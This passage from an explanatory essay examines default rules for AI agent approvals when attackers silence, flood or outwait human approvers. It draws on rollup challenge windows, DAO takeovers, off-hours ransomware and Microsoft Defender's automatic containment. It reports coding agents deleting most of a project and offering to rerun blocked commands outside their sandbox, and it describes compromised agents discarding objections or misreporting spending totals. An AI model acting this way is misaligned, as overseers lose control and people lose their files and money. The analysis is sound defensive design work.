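The New York Fed notified Bangladesh Bank of each payment only after making it, when an objection could do little more than start an attempt to recover the money. A veto window gives notice before the action, so an objection can still stop it. But the action goes ahead if nobody objects, so an attacker only has to keep every objector quiet until the window closes. Some blockchain systems protect billions of dollars this way, and their designers had to work out how long the window must be when someone is trying to silence objectors. Other blockchain organisations relied on votes that nobody was watching, and thieves emptied their treasuries.

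### How an optimistic rollup works

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. It also runs smart contracts, programs that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Space on Ethereum is limited, so services called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. The three leading optimistic rollups (Arbitrum, Base and Optimism) held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

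An optimistic rollup posts its results to Ethereum without proving them. Suppose an attacker posts a false result in which they own $10 million that other users deposited. Ethereum doesn't redo the calculation. The rollup's contract waits through a challenge period, and if nobody disputes the result by the end, it becomes final and the attacker can withdraw the money.

If someone challenges the result, the contract can determine who is right without repeating the whole calculation. The two sides split the calculation in half, identify the half they disagree about, and split that again. After about 20 rounds they have narrowed a million steps to one, and the contract checks that step. A correct challenger wins no matter how many people back the false result, so the rollup needs only one honest objector.

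The veto window also gives attackers a reason to block people's objections. L2BEAT, a group that tracks and rates rollups, explains in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* that someone who can keep transactions off Ethereum can't steal from an ordinary Ethereum account, because moving the money requires the owner's signature. On an optimistic rollup, however, the same attacker can post a false result, keep the challenge off the chain and take the deposits.

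### Why the window is about a week

L2BEAT says the length of the challenge period comes mainly from an assumption about censorship, and that the biggest misconception about the period is that it reflects how long a dispute takes. Ethereum relies on validators, computers whose owners have put up money, to agree on each block. Owners who together control more than half of that money can exclude any transaction. The remedy is a fork, in which everyone else moves to a version of the chain that shuts the censors out. L2BEAT allows 24 hours to detect the censorship and five more days to organise and activate the fork, which leaves one day of a seven-day window for the honest challenger.

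Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, give the general rule. If C is the longest total time for which an attacker can censor, and D is the time an honest party needs to make its moves without interference, the challenge period must be at least C + D. They put C at around a week for Ethereum, as a conservative estimate, and D at several hours. Where the objector is a person who may not be looking, noticing takes time too:

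window > longest assumed censorship + time to notice + time to respond

The formula fails if its first term, the length of time an attacker can censor, is set too low. If an attacker can censor for eight days, a seven-day window is too short even if the objector notices the false result within a minute. L2BEAT acknowledges that it knows of nobody who has worked out the details of a fork to end such censorship. Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days, but a commenter on L2BEAT's post points out that the fork that reversed a large theft that year took nearly a month.

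An attacker also doesn't have to censor continuously. In L2BEAT's example, a dispute takes about 70 moves, half of them by the honest side. Delaying each of those 35 moves by about five hours uses up a seven-day clock, and a five-hour delay may not look like an attack. Alvarez and colleagues therefore define C as the total length of all the interruptions, not the length of the longest one.

L2BEAT has since shortened the minimum window from seven days to five for rollups with its intermediate rating, as its *Stage 1 update* explains. These rollups already depend on a security council, a group that can replace the software instantly, and L2BEAT considers that a likelier danger than a dishonest majority of validators. It therefore no longer allows time for a majority attack, only one day for an attacker who bribes validators and four for network failures. Ethereum's worst past failure lasted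 12 hours, an eighth of those four days. Rollups seeking the highest rating still need seven days.

Arbitrum's window had already fallen below seven days by accident. Its developers had set the length assuming that Ethereum adds a block every 13 seconds. When the interval dropped to 12 seconds, the window shrank to six days and eight hours, which gave objectors about 16 hours less to act.

### What it costs to keep an objection out

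Bribery is a more practical way to censor than controlling half of Ethereum. For each block, one validator, the proposer, has the final say over which transactions go in. An attacker can pay proposers to leave the challenge out, while the defender offers them a fee to include it.

Berger and colleagues analyse this as a bidding game. The window contains T blocks, and the defender has to get N moves into it. The defender has a budget of D and the attacker a budget of A. The attacker can be sure of winning only if

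A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

The defender can split the budget into N equal offers and repeat the offer until it succeeds N times. The attacker has to beat that offer in nearly every block.

A day has 7,200 blocks, so an attacker with $100 billion can pay an average of about $14 million per block. If the defender has only one move to make, paying slightly more than that once will get the challenge in before the day ends. L2BEAT relies on this calculation for the one day it allows for bribery.

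For a full dispute on Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assume 60 moves over a week of 50,000 blocks. They set the attacker's budget at $10 billion, roughly what a successful theft would yield. Under their formula, the attacker's budget is about 832 times the defender's, so the defender needs around $12 million. About 2% of proposers use default software that makes censorship more expensive, and accounting for them lowers the defender's budget to $5.6 million.

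These are estimates from a model, and most of the researchers work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. The model assumes that proposers think only about the current block, and it omits a second kind of fee that rises when blocks stay full. The defender's main advantage is that the censor must pay throughout the window, so doubling its length roughly doubles the bill, while the defender needs only enough gaps to make the required moves. A longer timeout gave the finance manager no such advantage against flooding, because filler requests cost almost nothing to produce.

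### How BoLD counts delay

Arbitrum adopted its current dispute protocol, BoLD, in February 2025. The earlier protocol gave each side a clock that started with a full challenge period and ran only on that side's turn, so an attacker who moved slowly used up only their own time. But accomplices could stake money on the correct result, enter disputes against the attacker and lose as slowly as possible, which kept the honest challenger waiting. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that ten colluding parties could cause a delay of about 20 challenge periods. Arbitrum had therefore let only approved parties take part.

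BoLD has no one-on-one disputes. Each claim about the calculation has a timer that runs until someone posts a rival claim, and the time on it counts in the claim's favour. The two sides then split their claims into smaller ones, each with its own timer, and the contract combines the times to decide which original result wins.

If a censor delays an honest reply for two days, the false claim gains two days toward winning. The challenge period is longer than the total censorship the designers assume possible, so the false claim can't win through censorship alone if the honest side replies promptly whenever it can. Honest parties can also continue each other's work without trusting one another, because the deposit backs a particular history of the calculation rather than the person who posted it. BoLD settles all false claims within two challenge periods, however many an attacker posts.

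Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the current rules for its main chain, Arbitrum One, and the *Overview of BoLD* gives the maximum length of a dispute. ETH is Ethereum's currency.

| Rule | Current value |
|---|---|
| Time to challenge a posted result | About 6.4 days |
| Deposit to post a result, true or false | 3,600 ETH |
| Further deposits during a dispute | 555 or 79 ETH, depending on the stage |
| Longest possible dispute | Two challenge periods plus two days, or about 15 days |
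| Reward for those who fund the defence | 1% of the deposits the losing side forfeits |

The extra two days give Arbitrum's security council time to step in if the protocol is about to confirm a wrong result.

BoLD also has a delay buffer, meant mainly for chains that post their results to another rollup instead of to Ethereum. On these chains, a move normally passes through a sequencer, which orders transactions. If the sequencer is down or refuses the move, the sender has to wait 24 hours before bypassing it, so a dispute of 50 moves could take 50 days. The delay buffer gives the sequencer a total allowance for these delays. Once that is used up, the 24-hour wait falls to a short minimum. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, suggested an allowance of two days that recovers by one day for every 20 days of normal service.

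The delay buffer works the same way whether the sequencer is malicious or broken, so nobody has to establish which. Diagnosing censorship has proved difficult. L2BEAT describes a 2023 proposal by Ed Felten, one of BoLD's designers, for a contract that would report censorship if more than 34 of 688 consecutive block slots were empty. An attacker could wait for a favourable run of proposers before starting. The proposal included a correction for this, but its developers abandoned it in 2024 because of another possible attack.

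### Paying people to watch

A long window helps only if someone is checking the results. Every Arbitrum node, a computer that follows the chain, runs by default as a "watchtower", which alerts its operator to a false result but takes no action. Opposing that result requires a deposit of 3,600 ETH, the same as the attacker's. Several people can pool their money for the deposit and get it back if they are right, but they have to find each other and raise it within 6.4 days.

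Arbitrum pays about 3% to 4% annual interest on the deposit of whoever is posting honest results. It keeps the reward for defenders at 1% because an attacker could exploit a larger one by posting a false result, funding the honest side as well, and recovering much of the forfeited deposit as a reward. Neither payment compensates a watchtower's operator for checking results on a day when they are all correct.

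If the deposits deter attackers, false results should be rare, and watching for them then seems pointless. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes that even when checking takes little effort, assuming that someone else has checked takes less. *Looking for Attention* (2025) criticises earlier research for focusing on what happens after a dispute begins and assuming that at least one honest validator is watching. It proposes testing validators' attention at random.

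Extra watchers help only if they fail independently. If ten watchers each independently check a random half of the results, the chance that all ten miss a particular one is 1 in 1,024. But if they all wait for the same alert service to tell them when to look, a single fault in that service is enough to make all ten miss it.

### Build Finance and Synthetify

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages shared funds through smart contracts. Its members hold tokens that give them votes, and the contract carries out any proposal that passes. Many DAOs require votes from only a small share of tokens, so a few holders can decide for everyone who stays silent.

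Build Finance, a DAO set up to fund new blockchain projects, lost control of its treasury in February 2022. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) reports that someone proposed giving themselves the power to create new tokens. The proposal failed after a moderator spotted it and urged members on the chat service Discord to vote against it. The attacker moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time the program that announced proposals on Discord didn't pick up the proposal, which passed on 10 February.

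Voting lasted 24 hours. According to *Who Controls a DAO?*, holders of about 5,000 of the 130,000 tokens voted, all in favour. The attacker then created over a million new tokens, exchanged them for other people's money on two trading platforms, and took tokens from the treasury. The Block puts the total taken at around 160 ETH, worth about $470,000.

Accounts differ on why the alert never came. *Who Controls a DAO?* says the alert program broke, while Crypto News Australia's *Build DAO Loses $470,000 Through ‘Hostile Governance Takeover’* says the attacker disabled it. This was a blocking attack only if the attacker disabled the program; otherwise, the attacker benefited from a chance fault. Either way, the members' only effective notice depended on one program, and nobody had set up an alarm in case it went silent.

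Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* (2023) describes an attack on Synthetify, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The attacker submitted ten proposals that looked identical and used their own tokens to reach the minimum vote. Nine were empty and helped disguise the tenth, which sent about $230,000 to the attacker. By the time other members noticed, the money had gone to a service that hides where funds come from. About $90,000 was left in the treasury.

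Neodyme, a security firm that analysed the theft, says the attacker used the spam as a test as well as a distraction. The attacker could learn from the empty proposals whether anyone was paying attention, at little risk. A burglar can learn something similar by disturbing an alarm line to see whether the keyholder comes.

A warning can still work in a nearly abandoned organisation. In November 2023, someone tried to take over the treasury of Indexed Finance, another DAO, and a tip-off brought in enough opposing votes to defeat the proposal by about $90 worth of tokens. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, a former contributor alleged that the informant had first tried to blackmail the attacker for 40% of the proceeds, so the warning may have been a matter of luck.

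### Why the rollups had more protection

Build Finance's voting period was less than a sixth as long as Arbitrum's challenge period, but a longer one might not have saved it. If nobody checks for proposals and the only alert has failed, a proposal can go unnoticed for a week as easily as for a day. The condition on window length is useful only if someone will eventually notice the proposal, and in these DAOs there was no upper limit on how long that could take.

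Objectors also have less power in a DAO than in Arbitrum. A single Arbitrum challenger with a correct result and enough money for the deposits defeats any number of opponents, because the contract can check the calculation. A DAO's contract counts votes because it can't check whether a proposal is good. A member who noticed the Build Finance proposal would still have needed enough tokens, or enough allies available to vote, to outvote the attacker.

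Attacking a rollup is also expensive. An attacker who posts a false result risks losing 3,600 ETH, more than 20 times what the Build Finance attacker took. After a failed attempt, that attacker could move the tokens to a new wallet and try again. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the failure cost more than transaction fees.

Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko recommended that DAOs appoint a council with a veto. Blockworks asked whether a council would have saved Synthetify, where nobody had noticed the proposal, and he replied, "Pay the council to pay attention!" *Who Controls a DAO?* favours a different default, borrowed from company law, that counts an abstention as a vote against change. The Build Finance attacker would then have needed more than 65,000 tokens instead of about 5,000, whether or not the alert worked. An inactive DAO with this rule might be unable to decide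 anything, but it would keep its money.

### Applying the condition to an agent

Suppose the invoice agent announces the $18,000 transfer at 6 p.m. on Friday and pays unless the finance manager objects. She is back at work at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The company assumes that an attacker could then block her for up to 24 hours, and she needs an hour to read the notice and respond. The window must therefore last more than 88 hours, until after 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent must hold the money until the window closes, as a rollup does, or her objection will come too late.

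The company knows the manager's working hours, but it has little basis for choosing a 24-hour window. On Ethereum, a censor has to keep paying bribes or risk losing its own money when other validators fork the chain to exclude it. An attacker who controls the manager's phone can block it for a second day at almost no extra cost. Rollup designers also assume that Ethereum will eventually process every transaction, but nobody guarantees that for an email or a tap in an app. If her objection travels through the agent's own software, a compromised agent can discard it however long the window is.

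A second channel for objections, outside the agent's control, would help, and so would sending the notice separately to a second person. The company could also copy the idea behind BoLD's delay buffer by setting a limit on total time out of contact, after which the agent may no longer treat silence as consent. A stricter rule would pause the objection period whenever the channel is down.

Programs can also monitor rollups, because anyone can rerun the calculation at any hour and get the same answer. A company can't calculate whether an unfamiliar supplier is genuine. A program could object overnight to a payment with changed bank details, but it would miss a fraud that its rules don't describe. The company still depends on a person to catch those cases, and that person can't keep watch at all hours.

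Random attention tests would be easier to adopt. The company could occasionally announce a harmless dummy payment that the manager ought to veto, and see whether she does. The tests would take some of her time, so they would have to be rare. If she missed one, the company would learn that nobody was watching before an attacker found out.

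## Attackers who want the agent to do nothing

In most of the cases so far, the attacker needed something to happen, such as a payment, a login or a vote. Refusing every unanswered request would have stopped or at least slowed these attackers, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejection by default. That advice fails when the agent is asking permission to stop an attack, because the attacker then gains from the refusal.

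Suppose the company with the $18,000 invoice also has an agent that watches its computers for intruders. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent detects ransomware on an accountant's laptop. Ransomware encrypts files so that its operators can demand money to unlock them. The agent could disconnect the laptop from the network, but an analyst must approve this first, because disconnecting the wrong machine interrupts someone's work. The analyst is asleep. After 30 minutes the request times out and the system denies it by default. The laptop stays connected, and the ransomware encrypts the file server.

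This system failed closed with respect to the action, but someone thinking about the network might say it failed open, because the intruder's connection stayed up. Duo's term "fail safe" is similarly ambiguous.

### Ransomware outside office hours

Attackers launch most ransomware when an analyst like this one is off duty. Sophos, a security company, reports that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026), the data come from 661 cases in 70 countries that Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Some cases involved organisations that needed help responding to an attack, and others involved customers whose systems Sophos monitors.

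A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of 168 hours outside business hours, so attackers who chose times at random would still launch 76% of ransomware payloads off-hours. The actual share of 88% means that, hour for hour, they were about 2.3 times as likely to launch ransomware outside business hours as during them. Data theft shows little such preference, since Sophos puts 79% of it off-hours, close to the 76% expected by chance.

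Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it has an interest in a high figure, and its customers aren't a random sample of organisations. Staff at their desks may also stop some attacks before the ransomware runs, which would raise the off-hours share of the attacks that get that far. Whether attackers chose the hour or just succeeded more often then matters less to someone designing an approval rule, because about seven in eight payloads ran when an approver who works office hours would probably not have answered.

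Sophos also reports that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network. An intruder who gets in at 6 p.m. on Friday could reach it by 9:30 that night, with the whole weekend left.

The FBI and CISA warned about this in August 2021, just before the US Labor Day weekend. They had seen more high-impact ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends, and cited attacks that year over the Mother's Day, Memorial Day and Fourth of July weekends. They gave examples but no rate, so their warning can't be used to tell whether the preference for off-hours has grown since.

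### Why refusal can be what the attacker wants

Refusing by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Withholding a payment to a new supplier is fairly safe, because the money stays in the account and the supplier can wait. But some actions limit harm, such as disconnecting an infected machine, suspending a stolen account or freezing money on its way to a thief. The harm may have begun by the time an agent asks to take one of these actions, and a refusal lets it continue.

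Delay therefore has a cost, which can build up within minutes. In one attack that Microsoft describes, the intruders tried to encrypt machines about half an hour after they became active. A designer can weigh the cost of waiting against the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the alert is genuine, L the loss that disconnecting the machine now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. If nobody is going to answer in time, disconnecting is better than refusing when

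p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that wrongly disconnecting the accountant's laptop overnight costs $1,000 and that letting the ransomware spread costs $200,000. The agent should then disconnect the laptop if the probability p that the alert is real is above about 0.5%, even though nearly all alerts at that level would be false. If the machine is instead the server that runs the company's online shop, and a night offline costs $300,000, the threshold rises to 60%.

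The attacker can also cause the delay, often just by choosing when to attack. An intruder already inside the network may be able to intercept the approval request if it travels through an email or chat account they control, much as the New York Fed's questions went to a system the thieves controlled. They could also set off minor alerts on other machines to keep the analyst busy.

An attacker may want an agent to refuse to act when the action would protect the target, delay is harmful, and the attacker can cause that delay. If a security agent always refuses to act without an analyst's approval, a ransomware operator only needs the agent's request to go unanswered for 30 minutes. An invoice fraudster benefits from the same silence when an agent pays by default.

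The argument applies only to actions that actually protect, and an agent that has read planted text may misjudge which ones do. An attacker could present disabling the finance manager's account as a security measure. The company therefore has to decide in advance which actions count as protective. The argument also does not justify every protective action, as the online shop example shows. AWS's advice that a timeout should "typically" block the action leaves room for exceptions.

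### What Microsoft Defender does without asking

A company can authorise a few narrow protective steps in advance, so that nobody has to approve them at 2 a.m. Microsoft Defender, a widely used family of security products, has a feature of this kind called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications, identifies the machines and accounts an attacker is using, and cuts them off. It makes these decisions using several kinds of machine-learning model, including small language models.

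Microsoft lists four main steps that Defender can take. Defender can contain a device, which blocks communication with it, or isolate it, which cuts it off from nearly everything except security services. It can also disable an account, or contain it so that the account stays active but an attacker can't use it on protected machines. Other responses have waited for a person to act.

| Step | Does it wait for approval? | What happens if nobody responds |
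|---|---|---|
| Contain a device, or contain or disable an account | No | The step has already taken effect |
| Isolate a workstation (in preview) | No | The isolation lifts by itself after a set time |
| Remove a malicious file, where a company requires approval for all folders | Yes | After seven days, the request counts as rejected |
| Remove a malicious email | Yes, according to the manual | The request times out after a week |

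Defender's attack disruption contains devices without manual approval even when a company has set them to partial automation, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. A company can exempt a group of devices by turning off automated response for them, but Microsoft advises against doing this for more than a small number of devices.

In a Microsoft case study, a user at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file. Defender took 102 seconds after the first detection to work out what was happening and another 26 seconds to isolate the machine. Microsoft says no analyst had to act during those 128 seconds. This is a single incident chosen by the vendor, and nobody knows how far the attacker would have got without the isolation. Still, it suggests that even an analyst who was awake might have been too slow.

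To reverse a step, staff open the incident in Defender's portal, select the device or account, and release or re-enable it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. In a more recent edition of its instructions, Microsoft warns staff to finish investigating first, because releasing a machine too early could let the attacker resume.

Automatic isolation keeps the first timeout from helping the attacker, but the isolation's own time limit might help them. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* explains that the isolation lifts after a defined window unless someone ends it earlier. This limit protects the business from a long interruption. But if Defender isolates a laptop early on Saturday and the window closes before anyone investigates on Monday, the laptop reconnects to the network with anything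 the intruder left still on it.

### Protective steps that wait a week

According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, Defender treats a request to remove a malicious file as rejected if nobody approves it within seven days. That gives a busy analyst plenty of time to answer, but ransomware can finish encrypting files long before then. Defender required this approval by default for customers who signed up before 16 August 2020 and never set up device groups, while later customers got full automation.

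Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) points out that Defender may have spent years proposing removals that some of these older customers never approved. Everywan sells managed security, so it profits if companies worry about this, but its reasoning follows from the documented rule. Microsoft says that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with less automation. Microsoft is also a vendor, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

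Microsoft has since moved further towards acting without approval. In its notice *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), it announced that from September, detection and response on devices would run automatically as part of the antivirus software, not as a separate investigation. Everywan observes that Microsoft doesn't mention abolishing pending actions in the notice, so a company with an old setting still has reason to check it.

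If the separate investigation found the same threat on ten or more devices, Microsoft required a person to approve extending the investigation to them. Whether to require approval is a hard choice. There is good reason to ask, because a mistake on that scale would disrupt many people, but a threat on ten machines also needs a faster response than a threat on one. An attacker who spread quickly enough would have triggered the approval requirement.

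The default for email is less clear. Microsoft's manual of May 2026 says that every removal needs manual approval, and Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365* gives the one-week timeout. But a Microsoft roadmap entry, *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Similarity Clusters in AIR*, describes letting Defender approve its own pending actions against groups of similar malicious emails. A company that relies on either description should check what its own system does.

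### Provoking the defence

An attacker may also try to make the defence act too much. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the security-training organisation SANS Institute, argues that an attacker can trigger automatic containment so that a company's own defences lock out its staff.

Enriquez tried this on a test network with 18 user accounts by simulating an intruder using several of them. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible.

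Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher, meaning that at least 99 in 100 respond to a real attack. By the earlier formula, that justifies acting on a single machine unless a mistake would do more than 99 times the harm that acting could prevent. But the figure comes from ordinary use and may not hold when someone is trying to provoke containment. High precision also doesn't limit the total number of containment actions. If an attacker is using 18 accounts, disabling each one may be correct and still leave nobody at the company able to log in.

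This was a small test network, and an intruder who already controls an administrator's account can cause an outage without using Defender. The danger is greater if someone with a few ordinary accounts can get administrators' accounts disabled too, so companies should test whether this is possible on their own networks. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can use badly configured containment to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. An analyst might then be unable to log in to approve other protective steps or undo mistaken ones.

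Automatic containment can confuse staff even when it works. Enriquez describes an incident in spring 2025 in which a user typed a password into a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, mistook the changes for a spreading attack, and escalated to the company's security leadership. Defender's incident page now has a tag and a yellow banner for automatic actions, which should help analysts who look there first.

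Microsoft didn't comment on Enriquez's paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because even a few more minutes can give an attacker time to do serious damage. It recommends narrow exemptions instead of turning the feature off. A company could exempt an emergency administrator's account, so that someone can always undo a mistaken containment. But Defender won't disable that account if an attacker steals it, so the account needs strong protection.

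A limit on how many accounts Defender may disable without approval could have kept the test network running. But once Defender reached the limit, it would need approval for any further containment, and an attacker with more accounts than the limit would again benefit from a refusal. The company has to choose the limit by comparing the outage it can tolerate with the damage the remaining accounts could do. An outage from disabled accounts is often the smaller loss, since staff can re-enable an account but may not be able to recover encrypted files. For a hospital, though, a night without access to patient records could be the greater loss.

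### Users who switch approvals off

Even when nobody attacks, refusal also blocks legitimate work, and people who tire of this may switch the approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which first appeared in April 2026, offers some evidence from coding agents.

The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which an agent had misused files or had a flaw that could let it do so. Of these, 205 were issues that users had filed on the software site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's vulnerability database. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed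 its labels.

Of the 105 reports in which user review played a part, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. (The two add up to more than 105 because some reports involved both.)

In some reports, users turned off a safeguard because it blocked their work. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other users ran agents inside a sandbox that blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests. The agent would offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users disabled the sandbox.

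These figures can't show how many users switch approvals off or how much riskier that makes their agents, because people report when an agent goes wrong but not when automatic approval causes no trouble. The 80 reports aren't necessarily 80 accidents either, since only 158 of the 290 involved confirmed harm. The rest demonstrated a possible attack or described a weakness. The study's categories also don't include requests that timed out. But a user who starts a long job in the evening and finds the next morning that it stopped at the first unanswered request has much the same reason to turn the prompts off.

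The researchers propose making more actions reversible so that fewer need approval. They built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can keep working overnight but can't accept its own changes, so if the user never responds, the original files stay as they were. YoloFS still requires approval before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99% of the time) with fewer interruptions. However, the method only covers files, so it can't reverse actions such as paying an invoice.

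## Which default rules hold when the approver is silenced on purpose

Refusing every unanswered request keeps the $18,000 in the company's account but leaves the infected laptop on the network, so no single default suits both requests. A company can still compare defaults by working out how much an attacker would gain under each one by silencing its approvers.

### What makes a fallback robust

Approvers miss some requests even when nobody is attacking, so every fallback has an ordinary cost. A fallback is robust if an attacker who can cause silence at will gains little more than chance silence would give. The figure to look at is

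extra gain = gain when the attacker picks which requests go unanswered − average gain when chance picks them

This section covers attackers who block or flood the approver and those who wait until the approver is asleep, because all of them choose which request goes unanswered. Whether a default rule holds depends on what the attacker wants, so a rule that holds against one attacker can fail against another.

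The following figures are invented. A company's agents send 1,000 approval requests a month, and 2% go unanswered by chance. One request a month is harmful and would cost $100,000 if it went ahead. Refusing a legitimate request costs $50 in delay and staff time. Approvers who answer never make a mistake.

| Fallback | Monthly cost if silence comes by chance | If an attacker silences the harmful request | If an attacker blocks every request |
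|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $2,000 on average | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Refuse | About $1,000 | About $1,000 | About $50,000 |

When silence happens by chance, the harmful request has a 2% chance of going unanswered, so proceeding by default costs 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 on average. Refusing by default costs $50 for each of about 20 unanswered requests, or about $1,000 in total.

Approving by default is more fragile than refusing by default, even though each rule's worst case is about 50 times its cost when silence happens by chance. The attacker writes the invoice, so they choose the size of the loss from a default approval. They can ask for $900,000 instead of $100,000, or send ten invoices, and only the account balance limits them. If the agent refuses by default, the attacker can't do more damage than the delay causes, which here is $50 a request.

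Exploiting a default of refusal also takes more work for less reward. An attacker can get $100,000 by silencing one request when the default is approval, but when it is refusal, they have to block all the other requests for a month to do $50,000 of damage, and they receive none of that money. If the company notices and restores the channel after two days, the agent has refused about 67 requests, at a cost of $3,300.

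Delay can cost more than this. If each refusal cost more than about $100, blocking every request would do more damage with a default of refusing than with a default of proceeding. For the laptop with ransomware, a single refusal could cost $200,000. The company therefore has to do this calculation separately for each kind of action.

Calculating costs as if approvers go silent only by chance can also lead to the wrong rule. Suppose the harmful request would cost $40,000. Proceeding then costs $800 a month on average and refusing still costs about $1,000, so proceeding appears to save about $200 a month. If an attacker silences the approver for that one request, the company loses $40,000, more than 16 years of those savings.

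### Eight fallbacks against four attacks

In the first three columns of the table, the attacker wants the action to go ahead. In the last column, the action would protect the company and the attacker wants to prevent it. "Holds" means that silencing the approver gains the attacker little more than chance would.

| Fallback | Blocking | Flooding | Off-hours timing | Attacker who wants inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
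| Proceed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Refuse | Holds | Holds if the request goes unread | Holds | Fails |
| Wait without limit | Holds | Holds if the request goes unread | Holds | Fails for as long as the silence lasts |
| Proceed within a total budget | Limits the loss to the budget | Limits the loss to the budget | Limits the loss to the budget | Holds until the budget runs out |
| Move to a prepared safe state | Holds if the state is safe | Holds if the state is safe | Holds if the state is safe | Holds if the state limits the harm |
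| Pass to another approver | Holds if the attacker can't block both | Fails if both share a queue | Holds if the other is on duty | Holds if the other answers in time |
| Proceed after a veto window | Fails if the blocking outlasts the window | Fails if the notice goes unread | Holds if the window outlasts the absence | The action comes late |
| Run the window's clock only while the approver's device confirms receipt | Holds | Fails if the notice goes unread | Fails if the window closes before the approver returns | Fails if the attacker blocks the device |

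Proceeding fails in three columns, but it suits a protective step that is cheap to reverse, such as isolating one laptop overnight.

Refusing or waiting by default protects against flooding only if the approver never reaches the harmful request, because neither rule can reverse an approval given out of fatigue. The attacker may not have to create the flood. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attacker can time a dangerous request for a period when reviewers are already busy and approving without inspection, which for the finance manager might be the last day of the month.

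If a request waits instead of being refused, the approver can still approve it when she returns, so legitimate work is delayed rather than lost. But she also returns to a backlog. In the invented example, two days of blocking would leave 67 requests, which would take her more than three hours at three minutes each. She may give a harmful request among them less attention than she would have on an ordinary morning. The software should also repeat its original checks before acting on a late approval, because someone may have paid the invoice another way in the meantime.

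An unlimited wait may also have a limit that nobody chose. AWS warns that in AgentCore Runtime, its service for running agents, a session ends after 15 minutes if the agent stops responding to health checks, which can happen while it waits for a reviewer. AWS tells developers to run the wait separately from the health check. A developer who misses that advice has a 15-minute timeout, and the fallback is whatever happens when the session ends.

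### A budget for unanswered requests

With a total budget, the agent may proceed without an answer until its unanswered actions add up to a set amount, and after that it refuses. Suppose the company allows $5,000 of unanswered payments a month. If 20 requests go unanswered by chance and average $200 each, the agent can pay them all, for a total of $4,000. The $18,000 invoice exceeds the budget, so the agent refuses it, and an attacker who can block every answer gets at most $5,000 a month.

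The budget saves about $1,000 a month (20 × $50) compared with refusing. If an attack costs the full $5,000, the budget saves money overall as long as attackers succeed in fewer than about one month in five. A company that can't estimate how often it will face an attack can instead set the budget at an amount it can afford to lose.

The limit has to apply to the total, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents. One code sample in its *Tutorial 38* automatically approves any amount under $1,000 between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. and refuses everything else. It doesn't add the amounts up, so 100 payments of $999 would all go through. It also checks the hour but not the day, so Saturday afternoon counts as business hours. This is a teaching example, and it approves payments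 without waiting for an approver to fail to respond, but a developer could easily copy the same condition into a fallback.

As with pending caps, a budget for each agent isn't enough if an attacker controls several, so the company also needs one for all agents together. If a $5,000 budget resets each calendar month, an attacker could spend $5,000 just before midnight on the last day and another $5,000 just after. Counting spending over the previous 30 days prevents this. The software should also deduct each payment from the budget before releasing it, or two payments released at the same moment could both use the last of the money.

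Something outside the agent has to keep the running total. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a program, still in public preview, that decides whether to allow an agent's action. The program keeps no memory between decisions, so the surrounding system would have to supply the total each time. A compromised agent that can supply the total can report that it has spent nothing.

A budget is a standing permission that a person gives while they are still reachable. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations, but advises developers to tie each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource and to make it revocable. For riskier operations, it advises them either not to grant standing permission or to have someone reconfirm it at regular intervals. The same limits make sense for a budget. For instance, the company might let the agent spend it only on previously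 paid suppliers.

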